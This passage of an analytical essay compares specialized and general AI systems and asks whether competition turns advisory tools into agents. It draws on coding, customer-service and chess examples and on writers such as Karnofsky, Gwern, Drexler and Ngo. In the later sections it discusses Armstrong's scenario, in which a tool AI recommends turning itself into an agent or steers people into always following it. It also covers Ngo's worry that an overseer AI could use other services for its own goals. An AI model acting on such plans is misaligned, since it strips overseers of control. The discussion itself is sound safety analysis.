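Specializing o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates the participants, by 541 points. The selection procedure contributed 407 of those points, and this was the part that o3 replaced. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to write a second program that was slow but simple, and to check its fast program against it. OpenAI's engineers had built a cruder form of this cross-checking into o1-ioi by hand.

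The comparison favors o3 in some ways. OpenAI tested it on the olympiad problems after the contest, although its training data ended before the contest and a search found none of the problems in that data. OpenAI also used far more computing power to train o3 than o1. The experiment therefore compares a specialist built from an older model with a newer general model, and it doesn't show whether a version of o3 specialized for the contest would have beaten o3 itself.

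People still seem to think specialized versions are worthwhile. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and an answering procedure built specifically for IOI 2026. The engineers used the previous year's problems to choose between designs. This only partly fits Shah's prediction. He expected structured systems to move on to harder tasks, but the engineers returned to the same contest with a better model inside the structure.

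General models also overtook specialized systems in competition mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model read the new problems in ordinary language, finished within the contestants' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. OpenAI got the same score with a general reasoning model. Google had given Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, but didn't need to build a separate system for geometry.

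### Chess, proteins and storms

Chess is the best evidence against the prediction about structure. Stockfish, a leading chess program, combines a human-written search algorithm with a method of scoring positions. In 2017, it lost convincingly to Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by keeping their search and adding a small neural network to score positions. Stockfish then returned to the top of computer chess tournaments. The structured system recovered by adding a learned component, which Shah's account doesn't rule out but doesn't lead one to expect. AlphaZero also relied on a human-designed search, so it was not a fully integrated rival.

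Protein structure prediction supports Shah's view on integration but is evidence against the idea that broad models replace narrow ones. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted the distances between parts of a protein, and a separate procedure then worked out a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, used one network to produce the shape directly and was far more accurate. It is still a specialist and can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email.

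Google DeepMind's hurricane model is another specialist that learned from records, including decades of weather data and the paths of past storms. It competes mainly with physics-based simulations, and Stockfish mostly plays other chess programs. Their leads are therefore little evidence of how a general model would do if its developers trained it on the same data with as much care.

Chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting share some features that help specialists stay ahead. Their inputs are positions, molecules or grids of measurements, so training on internet text helps a model little. Feedback is exact or nearly exact, because the rules of chess determine who won, laboratories can determine a protein's shape, and forecasts can be compared with the weather that follows. Speed also matters in chess. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary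 computer, while a language model that reasons in words may need minutes to consider a few dozen.

A general model that can run programs can give its user a good chess move by running Stockfish, even if it can't match Stockfish on its own. The specialist still chooses the move, but the user deals only with the general system.

### A customer-service model

In 2026, some companies that had built their products on general models began to train their own. Nearly all the published results come from these companies, which benefit from favorable results.

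Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from other companies' customers. Fin's main answering model used to be Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* announced Apex 1.0 as the replacement for Sonnet and described it as better, faster and cheaper than any other model for the job. According to figures Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 both reached 71.1%. Fin handles about two million conversations a week, so a two-point lead would mean about 40,000 more resolved issues weekly, if the difference holds outside the test.

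Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 by then, so Apex may not have been compared with the strongest model available. Intercom also reports that one large customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. But that customer was switching from Sonnet 4.0, a much older model, so the improvement doesn't show how Apex compares with current models.

To explain why its lead might last, Intercom says in Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck* that Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were no better than Sonnet 4.0 at its task. Fergal Reid, its chief AI officer, thinks some tasks need only so much intelligence, and that a clothing store would do better to hire an experienced shop assistant than a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. If he is right, general progress stops helping once a model is good enough, and a specialist can keep an advantage in judgment and manner. This challenges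 the view that general models eventually win everywhere. However, Intercom had spent a long time adjusting the rest of its software while using Sonnet 4.0, which may have put the newer models at a disadvantage.

The next version, Apex 2.0, counts somewhat against Reid's explanation. Fin reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than with Apex 1.0 and attributes the gains to "a stronger base model with new post-training data". Fin doesn't separate the two causes, but if the base model contributed much, then general ability still improves performance on the task.

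Intercom compares Apex 2.0 only with its predecessor. A related model for multi-step requests, such as those that require several checks under a company's rules, had 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5. Intercom calls Sonnet 5 the best frontier model it tested for this work but does not name the others. Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE* reports that Sonnet 5 scored 43.7% on a software engineering test, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 65.5%. Programming skill may not carry over to customer service, but a buyer would want to see Fable 5 in Intercom's comparison.

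### A coding model on its home ground

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained entirely for software engineering and released in March. Cursor tested the model on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. The task descriptions are deliberately vague, with a median length of 390 characters, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* reported that Composer 2 scored 61.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and behind GPT-5.4 at 63.9.

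By July, Cursor had released Composer 2.5 and made the benchmark harder. Some results from Cursor for version 3.2 of the test were:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 70.5% | $17.32 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | $1.51 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 60.8% | $2.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 56.8% | $0.82 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 47.7% | $0.39 |

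Scores on the two versions of the test aren't comparable, but Composer's gap to the leader is still informative. It grew from under 3 points in March to over 14 in July, even though Cursor had improved Composer in between. The gap grew partly because general models ran at very expensive settings. Still, the conditions favored the specialist over general models, because this was Cursor's own test, run in the software that Composer had trained in.

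Composer 2.5 kept a lead on price. The cheapest general model that matched its score cost nearly twice as much per task, and no cheaper model scored within 8 points of it. Users who wanted acceptable code at the lowest price had a good reason to choose it. However, Cursor calculated these costs from list prices, and it sets Composer's price.

The benchmark changed again in the autumn, and scores fell sharply. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting went from 70.0% to 46.6%. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a copy of the results from November 16, shows Gemini 4 Carbon leading version 4.0 with 60.4%, followed closely by Claude Fable 5.2. No Composer or GPT-6 model was among the top 43 of the 58 entries, though GPT-6 may have been absent because OpenAI was withdrawing its models from Cursor. IDC (2026) gives November 12 as the date when Cursor's direct access would end because of SpaceX buying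 the company.

These results fit the second half of Shah's prediction better than the programming olympiads do. A general model replaced the specialist inside the system, but engineers still had a lot to build. As the tasks get harder, the structure moves from the model into the software around it. Fable 5.2 took an average of 218 steps per task at its maximum setting, using software that people designed to let it search files, run commands and check results. Cursor credits part of the model's score to improvements in that software and the prompts.

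### Rebuilding on a newer base

The o1-ioi system was a specialist built once, so each new general model reduced its advantage. Apex 2.0 was rebuilt on a better base, so it inherits that base's improvements and its builder only has to add the specialized part again.

Suppose specialization adds s points to the score of any base model, general models gain g points a month, and the base is d months behind the best general model when the specialist comes out. If the builder releases a new version every k months, the specialist's lead just before each release is

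s − g · (d + k)

It stays ahead throughout only if

k < s / g − d

If specialization adds 10 points, general models improve by one point a month, and the specialist's base model is four months behind, the specialist starts six points ahead. The builder then has to release a new version at least every six months to stay ahead. If general models improve by two points a month instead, the initial lead shrinks to two points and the limit falls to one month.

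The formula assumes that s stays the same from one base to the next, which is probably optimistic. o3 learned on its own much of what OpenAI had added to o1 by hand, so the same additions would have helped o3 less. But s can grow if the builder collects useful data faster than the makers of general models do. Intercom is betting on this, since it has records of customer conversations that Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

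The Composer 2 report describes in unusual detail what a build requires. Cursor first chose a base model, comparing candidates on how well they predicted its own code, their knowledge of programming, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor then trained the model further on data that was mostly code, in three stages: a long one on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, a shorter one on passages of up to 256,000, and a brief round of fine-tuning on selected tasks. To check that this training was worthwhile, Cursor tested it on a smaller model and found that the better the model had become at predicting Cursor's code, the more it gained from the reinforcement learning that followed.

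In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempted realistic tasks with the same tools it would have in the finished product. Cursor rewarded correct code, but also had to reward good style and clear communication, and penalize wasted effort on easy requests. Training also produced new problems, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments, which Cursor adjusted the rewards to stop. A team that switches to a new base model will probably have to correct a different set of problems.

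Much of this work carries over to the next version, because the practice tasks, the simulated working environment and the grading programs don't depend on the base model. Earlier specialists can even help. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how previous versions automatically set up and check the environments in which later ones train. But the test needs replacing. The median task in the third version of CursorBench was more than twice as large as in the first, because developers had started giving agents bigger jobs. A specialist tuned to last year's requests may be falling behind both what its users now ask for and what its rivals can do.

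Rebuilding a specialist doesn't always require a new base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 uses the same base as Composer 2. Cursor describes the newer version as substantially better at long tasks. But by July, Composer 2.5 had fallen almost 5 points behind Kimi K3 on Cursor's test. Kimi K3 is a later general model from the developer of Composer's base, and it cost six times as much per task.

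A small organization has far less work to do. The rheumatology clinic would already have its labels and its test, so it could train a new adapter on a newer base model in an afternoon. The new version would improve most on letters that need general medical knowledge, and little on those that depend on the clinic's own conventions, which the old version had already learned.

After Composer 2.5, Cursor helped build a broader model, Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained the model with Cursor and released it on July 8. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* calls it the first model the company has built for more than software engineering, and says that the training added research papers, science problems and other office work to trillions of tokens from Cursor's users. Grok 4.5 scored more than 10 points above Composer 2.5 on CursorBench 3.2, but that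 lead is somewhat inflated because Cursor had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in the training data. Cursor also changed direction after it was sold to an owner that already sold a general model, so the change may owe as much to business strategy as to engineering. Cursor used the specialized model, Composer 2.5, in developing its replacement, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*.

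## Does competition turn tools into agents?

Competition pushes AI systems from giving advice toward taking action. It pushes much harder where decisions are frequent and urgent and mistakes do little harm. This pressure does not by itself favor general systems over narrow ones. Several of the specialized systems described so far, including Cursor's Composer and Intercom's Fin, already carry out tasks instead of advising a person, and most of the standard examples of agents replacing tools are also narrow systems.

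### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with the dangers of powerful AI. He thought the institute assumed without argument that such an AI would be an agent pursuing goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part of his critique that proposes an alternative, *tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

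Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely results and other actions that would score well, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can build either one if they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. He therefore expected AGI to be a tool by default, and thought such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

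Karnofsky also answered two objections. Some people said a tool would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, and that people could drop particular steps of human review once they had learned from experience that this was safe. Others predicted that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that security measures were the way to stop them. This concedes a lot, because it responds to competitive pressure without showing that the pressure is weak.

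Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he announced that his views on AI risk had changed, and he gave his reasons in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it hard to see how a system had reached its answer. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

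These doubts concern what developers can build, not what customers will choose, and he may have become too pessimistic about what developers can build. The general models in Roberts's test served only as tools, so capable general tools exist, even if nobody can fully inspect their reasoning.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents even if developers can build good ones. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's approval takes up a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

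1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can't make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, making the program ten times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed. A competitor who lets the program trade alone isn't limited by a person's delay.

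The benefit of removing the person also grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose a general model takes 3 seconds to sort a letter and a doctor takes two minutes to check the result. Switching to a specialist that answers in 0.3 seconds shortens the total only from 123 seconds to 120.3, so the specialist's speed matters little while a person still approves each answer. Removing the doctor makes the process 41 times faster with the general model and 401 times faster with the specialist.

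In most organizations, the cost of labor probably matters more than the delay. Several doctors can check letters at once, and the patients will wait days or months anyway. But at the Chilean hospital's rate of about 7,700 referrals a year, two-minute checks would take 257 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $25,700 a year, compared with $31 for the general model's computing in the earlier example.

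Gwern also describes cases where human involvement starts to make results worse. In "advanced chess," people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters could contribute by choosing among moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices can also lose the skill needed to correct them, as some drivers do when they follow GPS directions.

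### What a check is worth

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations, and fear of rare disasters or simultaneous failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure will always be there. Its strength depends on what mistakes cost. Checking every decision pays for itself if

c < p · L

where c is the cost of one check, p is the share of decisions in which the check prevents a mistake, and L is the cost of that mistake. Two minutes of a doctor's time costs $3.33. If failing to notice an urgent patient costs $10,000, the checks are worth paying for as long as they catch at least one such patient in every 3,000 letters.

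Current models probably make that mistake more often than this. Even the best ones in Roberts's test disagreed with the panel on two letters in twenty, though not all disagreements are dangerous. As models improve, p falls and c stays the same, so the checks become harder to justify. If doctors stop reading carefully, p also falls, and the clinic pays for checks that no longer work.

Competition can lead organizations to remove the checks too early if other people bear the harm from mistakes. A hospital has a good reason to keep the doctor if it must compensate every patient it fails, but otherwise it may drop the doctor to save $25,700 a year and leave patients to bear the harm. Governments can affect how quickly tools become agents by changing liability rules.

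An organization can also have people check only some decisions. If the model sends its least certain 5% of letters to a doctor, the average time per letter is 3 + 0.05 × 120 = 9 seconds, nearly 14 times faster than checking everything. This is safe only if those letters include most of the model's mistakes. The system acts as an agent for 95% of letters and as a tool for the rest, so a clinic can get most of the savings while doctors still approve the least certain letters.

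### Choosing what to learn

Gwern puts more weight on a different argument, that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses what to compute, which data to learn from and what experiments to run should become better at prediction as well as action. If so, an agent would be better than a tool even at giving advice.

*Active learning*, in which a system selects the examples it wants labeled, is the clearest case. Suppose patients are urgent whenever one blood measurement is above an unknown cutoff, and a clinic wants to estimate that cutoff well enough to misclassify about 1% of patients. With randomly chosen patients, it needs roughly 100 labels. If the system always requests a label for a patient in the middle of the remaining uncertain range, each label halves that range, and seven are enough. In general, the number of labels needed for an error rate of ε falls from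 about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Gwern presents this as a toy-problem result, and real tasks rarely depend on a single cutoff.

He finds similar choices at every stage of building and using a neural network:

| Where the choice occurs | Example | Must the finished system act in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | Which parts of the input to focus on, and how long to compute | No |
| Training | Which examples to use next, and how much to change the weights | No |
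| Data collection | Which cases to have labeled | No, the builder can do this |
| Design | How many layers the network has | No, the builder can do this |
| Experiments | Which moves or treatments to try | Only if it keeps learning after release |

The experiments matter because any fixed collection of data lacks some knowledge. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that no human game had reached. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no person would play them. The gap can be more basic in robotics, where a collection of random arm movements might not include a single successful grip.

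Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train and sometimes need more data. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but expects it to give better results in the end.

The argument is convincing about how developers should build AI, but most of the choices it covers happen before the customer receives anything. An agent can do the building and deliver a tool, as the agents in PostTrainBench did. Gwern himself imagines a service in which a user uploads examples and says how serious different errors would be. A network then searches for the best design, using what it learned from thousands of earlier requests, and the user sends new queries to the resulting system. This closely resembles Drexler's service for developing new services.

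A system does make some useful choices while answering. For example, the small medical model in the DeepLens study did much better with a staged procedure that included a literature search. But a literature search does not itself affect the patient, so a system can choose its own searches and still leave the treatment to a doctor. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2012 when he suggested that a tool might have a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data.

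When a reader raised Gwern's argument against Drexler's model, Rohin Shah replied that separate services can improve the cognition of other services, so the collection can keep getting better without being a single agent. He still expected integrated agents to do better in the long run, but the benefits of integration would also apply to tools.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gave a different answer. He accepted that people would build useful agents and that humans need not approve everything, but he regarded agency as a specialization. He argued that it is very hard to find a better way to turn computing into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5 went into the general predictor, which was then lightly adapted into a chatbot.

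His estimate describes a model from 2022 and is probably too high for many current ones. OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, gained much of their skill through reinforcement learning. His account still fits many of the specialists described earlier, which start from a broad predictor and add comparatively little training. If agency is also something added to the predictor, a provider can add it for one task at a time.

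### Does every agent contain a tool?

Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. The behaviors available to a tool, T, are therefore a subset of those available to an agent, A. If V measures how good the results of a behavior are, then

best V in A ≥ best V in T

because adding options can't make the best option worse.

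Gwern states that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to exceed the losses. Both conditions can fail in a clinic. An agent that can move appointments might have to move thousands before it learned which changes help patients, and patients would suffer from the experiments. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but customers have to choose between the agents and tools that developers have managed to train.

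The proof also omits costs that come with the ability to act, whether or not the system uses it. A hospital that gives an AI access to its booking system has to restrict that access, record what the AI does and accept liability for it. Someone who tampers with the AI's input might make it cancel appointments, which couldn't happen if it only returned a category. If these costs total K, the agent is worth having only if

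best V in A − best V in T > K

For a system that rarely needs to act, the difference on the left may be close to zero.

The same form of proof would show that a general model always matches a specialist, since a general model could restrict itself to one task. In practice, general models often do worse, because training is imperfect and unused capacity costs money. An unused ability to act can be a disadvantage for the same reasons.

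### A plan to become an agent

Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that tools may become agents even without competition. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, using only the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it. The more capable the AI, the better this plan looks.

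The plan need not be so obvious. It might recommend copying the AI's software into another system, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. In the second case, people would still carry out every action, but the AI would in effect choose what they did.

One objection in the discussion below the post is that a person can give a tool a bounded task and tell it to stop afterward. A route planner asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't give directions to anywhere else. The reply is that a tool can stop after proposing a plan that would make it an agent. This is correct, but someone has to accept the plan and carry it out. A reviewer who recognized that a plan would give the AI new powers could reject it.

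Armstrong's argument also assumes a very broad tool, one that can plan for almost any goal and understands what it could do as an agent. A classifier that can output only five waiting times can't propose anything. If he is right about the danger of general planning tools, a provider has a reason to keep its tools narrow.

### Tactics and strategy

Drexler agreed that competition would lead people to hand over many decisions to AI. In his 2019 report he gave missile defense, vehicle control and financial trading as examples of *tactical* tasks, where a slow response means losing. He thought *strategic* decisions were different because they are less urgent, the stakes are higher and people may not agree on what counts as success. An AI good enough to make excellent strategic decisions is also good enough to suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its ability and still make the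 decisions themselves.

People can deliberate slowly and still respond fast if they approve the response in advance. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop, but it provides for immediate retaliation. Drexler suggested that a leader facing an emergency nobody had planned for could scan a short list of good options and pick one by instinct. He concluded that handing over strategic control would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, and that senior decision makers would probably keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

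Amdahl's law supports him as long as carrying out a strategy takes much longer than choosing it. If a company's board spends one week choosing a plan and the company spends 51 weeks carrying it out, removing the board makes the process only 2% faster. But if AI cuts the 51 weeks to one, the board takes up half the time, and removing it would double the speed, as in the trading example. A decision that counts as strategic today may become a bottleneck once AI speeds up the work around it.

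Drexler extended his view to security, arguing that defenders who already had advanced AI services could prepare far greater resources than an attacker has and then deliberate at a human pace. This argument is plausible when a large country faces a small group. The argument is less helpful when two equally matched rivals both have such services and each fears that the other will act first.

Ngo's objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* is about the quality of human work rather than its speed. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, Ngo sees no reason to keep the executive. He expects the company's narrow systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant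 than other AI risk scenarios. In 2023, Drexler wrote that dangerous agents might emerge with relative ease in a world of AI services.

Advanced chess is some evidence for Ngo's view, since human partners eventually stopped improving on the programs' moves. But the rules of chess define what counts as winning, whereas a chief executive helps decide what the company should try to achieve and answers to owners, courts and employees for the results. A board can have reasons to keep a person in charge even if they never improve a forecast. Those reasons may not last if rival companies do better without a person in charge.

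A company could also remove the executive without merging its systems. It could have separate agents for purchasing, pricing and hiring, with no person approving their decisions. Ngo thinks efficiency favors a merger, partly because many tasks use similar faculties, but that claim is separate from his point about human approval.

### Two simulated economies

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report from the American research organization RAND, estimates how much an economy would lose by allowing only tools. In the report's "Tool World," AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In its "Agent World," AI systems work on their own and can multiply. The two economies produce output as follows:

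Tool World: Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A · (L + ω · N))^(1 − α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α is 0.35. If the agents together do as much work as all the human workers, the term in the inner brackets doubles and output rises by 57%, even before AI affects research.

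Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI raises each human researcher's output by 10% to 90%. In Agent World, AI systems do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys and how much each agent needs. Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, choosing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

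| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times that of Tool World, but a few runs with explosive growth raise this figure a lot. If each world grew at its median rate for twenty years, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large, which is still a large difference. In about 2% of runs, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing, Tool World grew faster by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. The most important uncertain value was how many agents a given amount of computing can support.

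The report's assumptions strongly favor agents. It assumes that every agent is at least as productive as an average worker and can substitute perfectly for one, that agents are safe, and that the economy adjusts to them without unemployment or political conflict. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits only Tool World. The report therefore estimates how much agents would add to growth if they work as hoped, but provides little evidence that they will.

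Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be equally attractive, despite this prize, if its safety and other unmodeled benefits were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. Someone who thinks agents carry a serious risk of catastrophe could easily value safety that highly. But a single company receives the profits from its agents, not the benefits of a safer world. The model can't show how strongly this would affect behavior, because it has only one economy and no competing companies or countries.

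Sytsma also describes Tool World as a collection of narrow systems and Agent World as the possible arrival of AGI, so the two worlds differ in both agency and breadth. Yet the equations require only that AI systems do human work without people. A collection of narrow agents could supply the same N if it included an agent for every job and could quickly add agents for new ones.

### How much freedom people give agents

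Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides direct evidence of how people use agents, which it defines as AI systems that can take actions through other software, such as running code or sending messages. It analyzes Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and almost a million individual actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code usually works for about 45 seconds before it finishes or stops for another reason. The longest 0.1% of its stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

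Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step approval with watching and intervening, which avoids much of the delay in Gwern's example. However, people who use an agent for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

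A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

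One would expect this pattern if people first hand over decisions where mistakes do little harm. Programmers can test code before using it and undo a bad change. But the evidence is limited because Anthropic sells these agents, saw only its own customers' use, and relied on Claude to classify the actions. It also couldn't tell whether a person reviewed the work later. Users do want agents to act, according to these data, but convenience may explain this as well as competition does.

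Use has continued to grow. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. It reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, so they are clearly paying for more than advice.

### Why the winner could be a narrow agent

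In his further reading, Gwern describes Drexler's report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Drexler had no objection to narrow agents, and Gwern's own examples of successful automation are mostly narrow, such as trading programs, autopilots and chess programs. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained to account for the later effects of its recommendations. One of its developers called this the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, but the new system, like the old one, only recommended videos.

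Competition on speed can even favor a narrow agent over a general one. Once no person has to approve each step, the system's response time limits how fast the work gets done. The DOOM controller, for example, was about twenty times faster than the fastest general model tested against it. Competition on price can also favor narrow agents, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 was cheaper than the leading general models. A clinic that wanted an agent to book rheumatology appointments could commission one that did only that.

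Even if competition turns tools into agents, it will favor general agents only if a single broad agent does the work better or more cheaply than a collection of narrow ones. Shah predicts a version of this, that integrated systems will overtake structured ones. In his summary of Drexler's report, he cites computer vision and language processing as fields where this has already happened. If the same holds for whole jobs, an agent that handles a patient's entire visit will do better than separate agents for triage, booking and records. The evidence on transfer makes this plausible for tasks that share a lot of context, but much less so for unrelated ones.

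Bostrom makes another version of this argument in a passage that Gwern quotes. He argues that a modern economy contains too many tasks for developers ever to write special software for them all, and that the tasks would have changed by the time they finished. This argument was strong when people needed months to build each specialized system. It is weaker now that some take seconds to build and agents can complete others within ten hours, but it remains strong for tasks that come up once or that lack the examples and tests a builder needs.

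Some customers may also want an agent with an open-ended assignment, such as earning as much money as possible by any legal means. A provider can't prepare a specialist for this in advance, because finding out which tasks to do is part of the job. The agent could order specialists as it needed them, but it would have to understand many fields to know what to order.

Ngo raises the same difficulty for any large collection of services. An overseer has to divide up unfamiliar work, assign the parts and notice when the plan is failing, perhaps over months. He expects the overseer to need a broad understanding of the world, and he worries that it could use the other services to pursue its own goals. He guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well a divided overseer performs compared with a unified one, and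 competition would favor a general agent only if the unified one performed better.

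## Does building specialists still require a general system?

Building a specialist that works with language usually still requires a general system. A general model provides the starting weights, often writes the training examples, and increasingly does the engineering. Drexler replies that development itself divides into narrower services, and parts of it do. But interpreting an unfamiliar request and handling cases that no specialist covers require broad ability, which current systems get from general models or from people.

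### Three arrangements

A provider can have one general system do every task, have a general system build specialists and delegate work to them, or have narrow services do everything, including developing new services, as in Drexler's original model.

| | General system does everything | General system builds and delegates | Narrow services do everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets a new request? | The general system | The general system | A service that turns requests into specifications |
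| Who supplies training data? | Nobody, apart from examples in the prompt | The customer's records and the general system's own answers | The customer's records and services that find or simulate data |
| Who handles what no specialist covers? | The general system | The general system | Services that adapt or build a specialist, after a delay |

Suppose the rheumatology clinic receives a letter about a pregnant patient whose joint pain may come from an infection, and its specialist system has never processed a similar case. A general system can read the letter without preparation. If the clinic uses both kinds of system, the specialist sorts the ordinary letters and passes this one on, provided that it identifies the letter as unusual. With narrow services alone, one service has to detect that the letter is outside the specialist's range, and another has to adapt the specialist while a patient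 who may need urgent care waits. The clinic could sensibly send the letter to a doctor instead, but then the AI services would not be comprehensive.

### Teacher, base and builder

General models contribute to most of the language specialists described so far in at least one of three ways. A general model can be the teacher, as when GPT-5.4-nano's decisions became the training data for the home-care specialist. It can be the base, as Kimi K2.5 was for Cursor's Composer. It can also build the specialist, as in PostTrainBench.

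*String* (2026) describes an operating system for AI agents in which every app is a text file, and it gives a small example of what the base model contributes to a specialist. The researchers fine-tuned four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on recordings from one installation, then tested them on 20 new tasks. Before tuning, the models solved between 12 and 17 tasks. Afterwards, three of them solved two or three more, and the fourth still solved 17. But all four cut the number of tokens they wrote per task by between half and four-fifths, because they no longer had to explore the software or retry badly formed commands. The tuning mainly taught the models to use one system efficiently, since the base models already had most of the ability to do the tasks.

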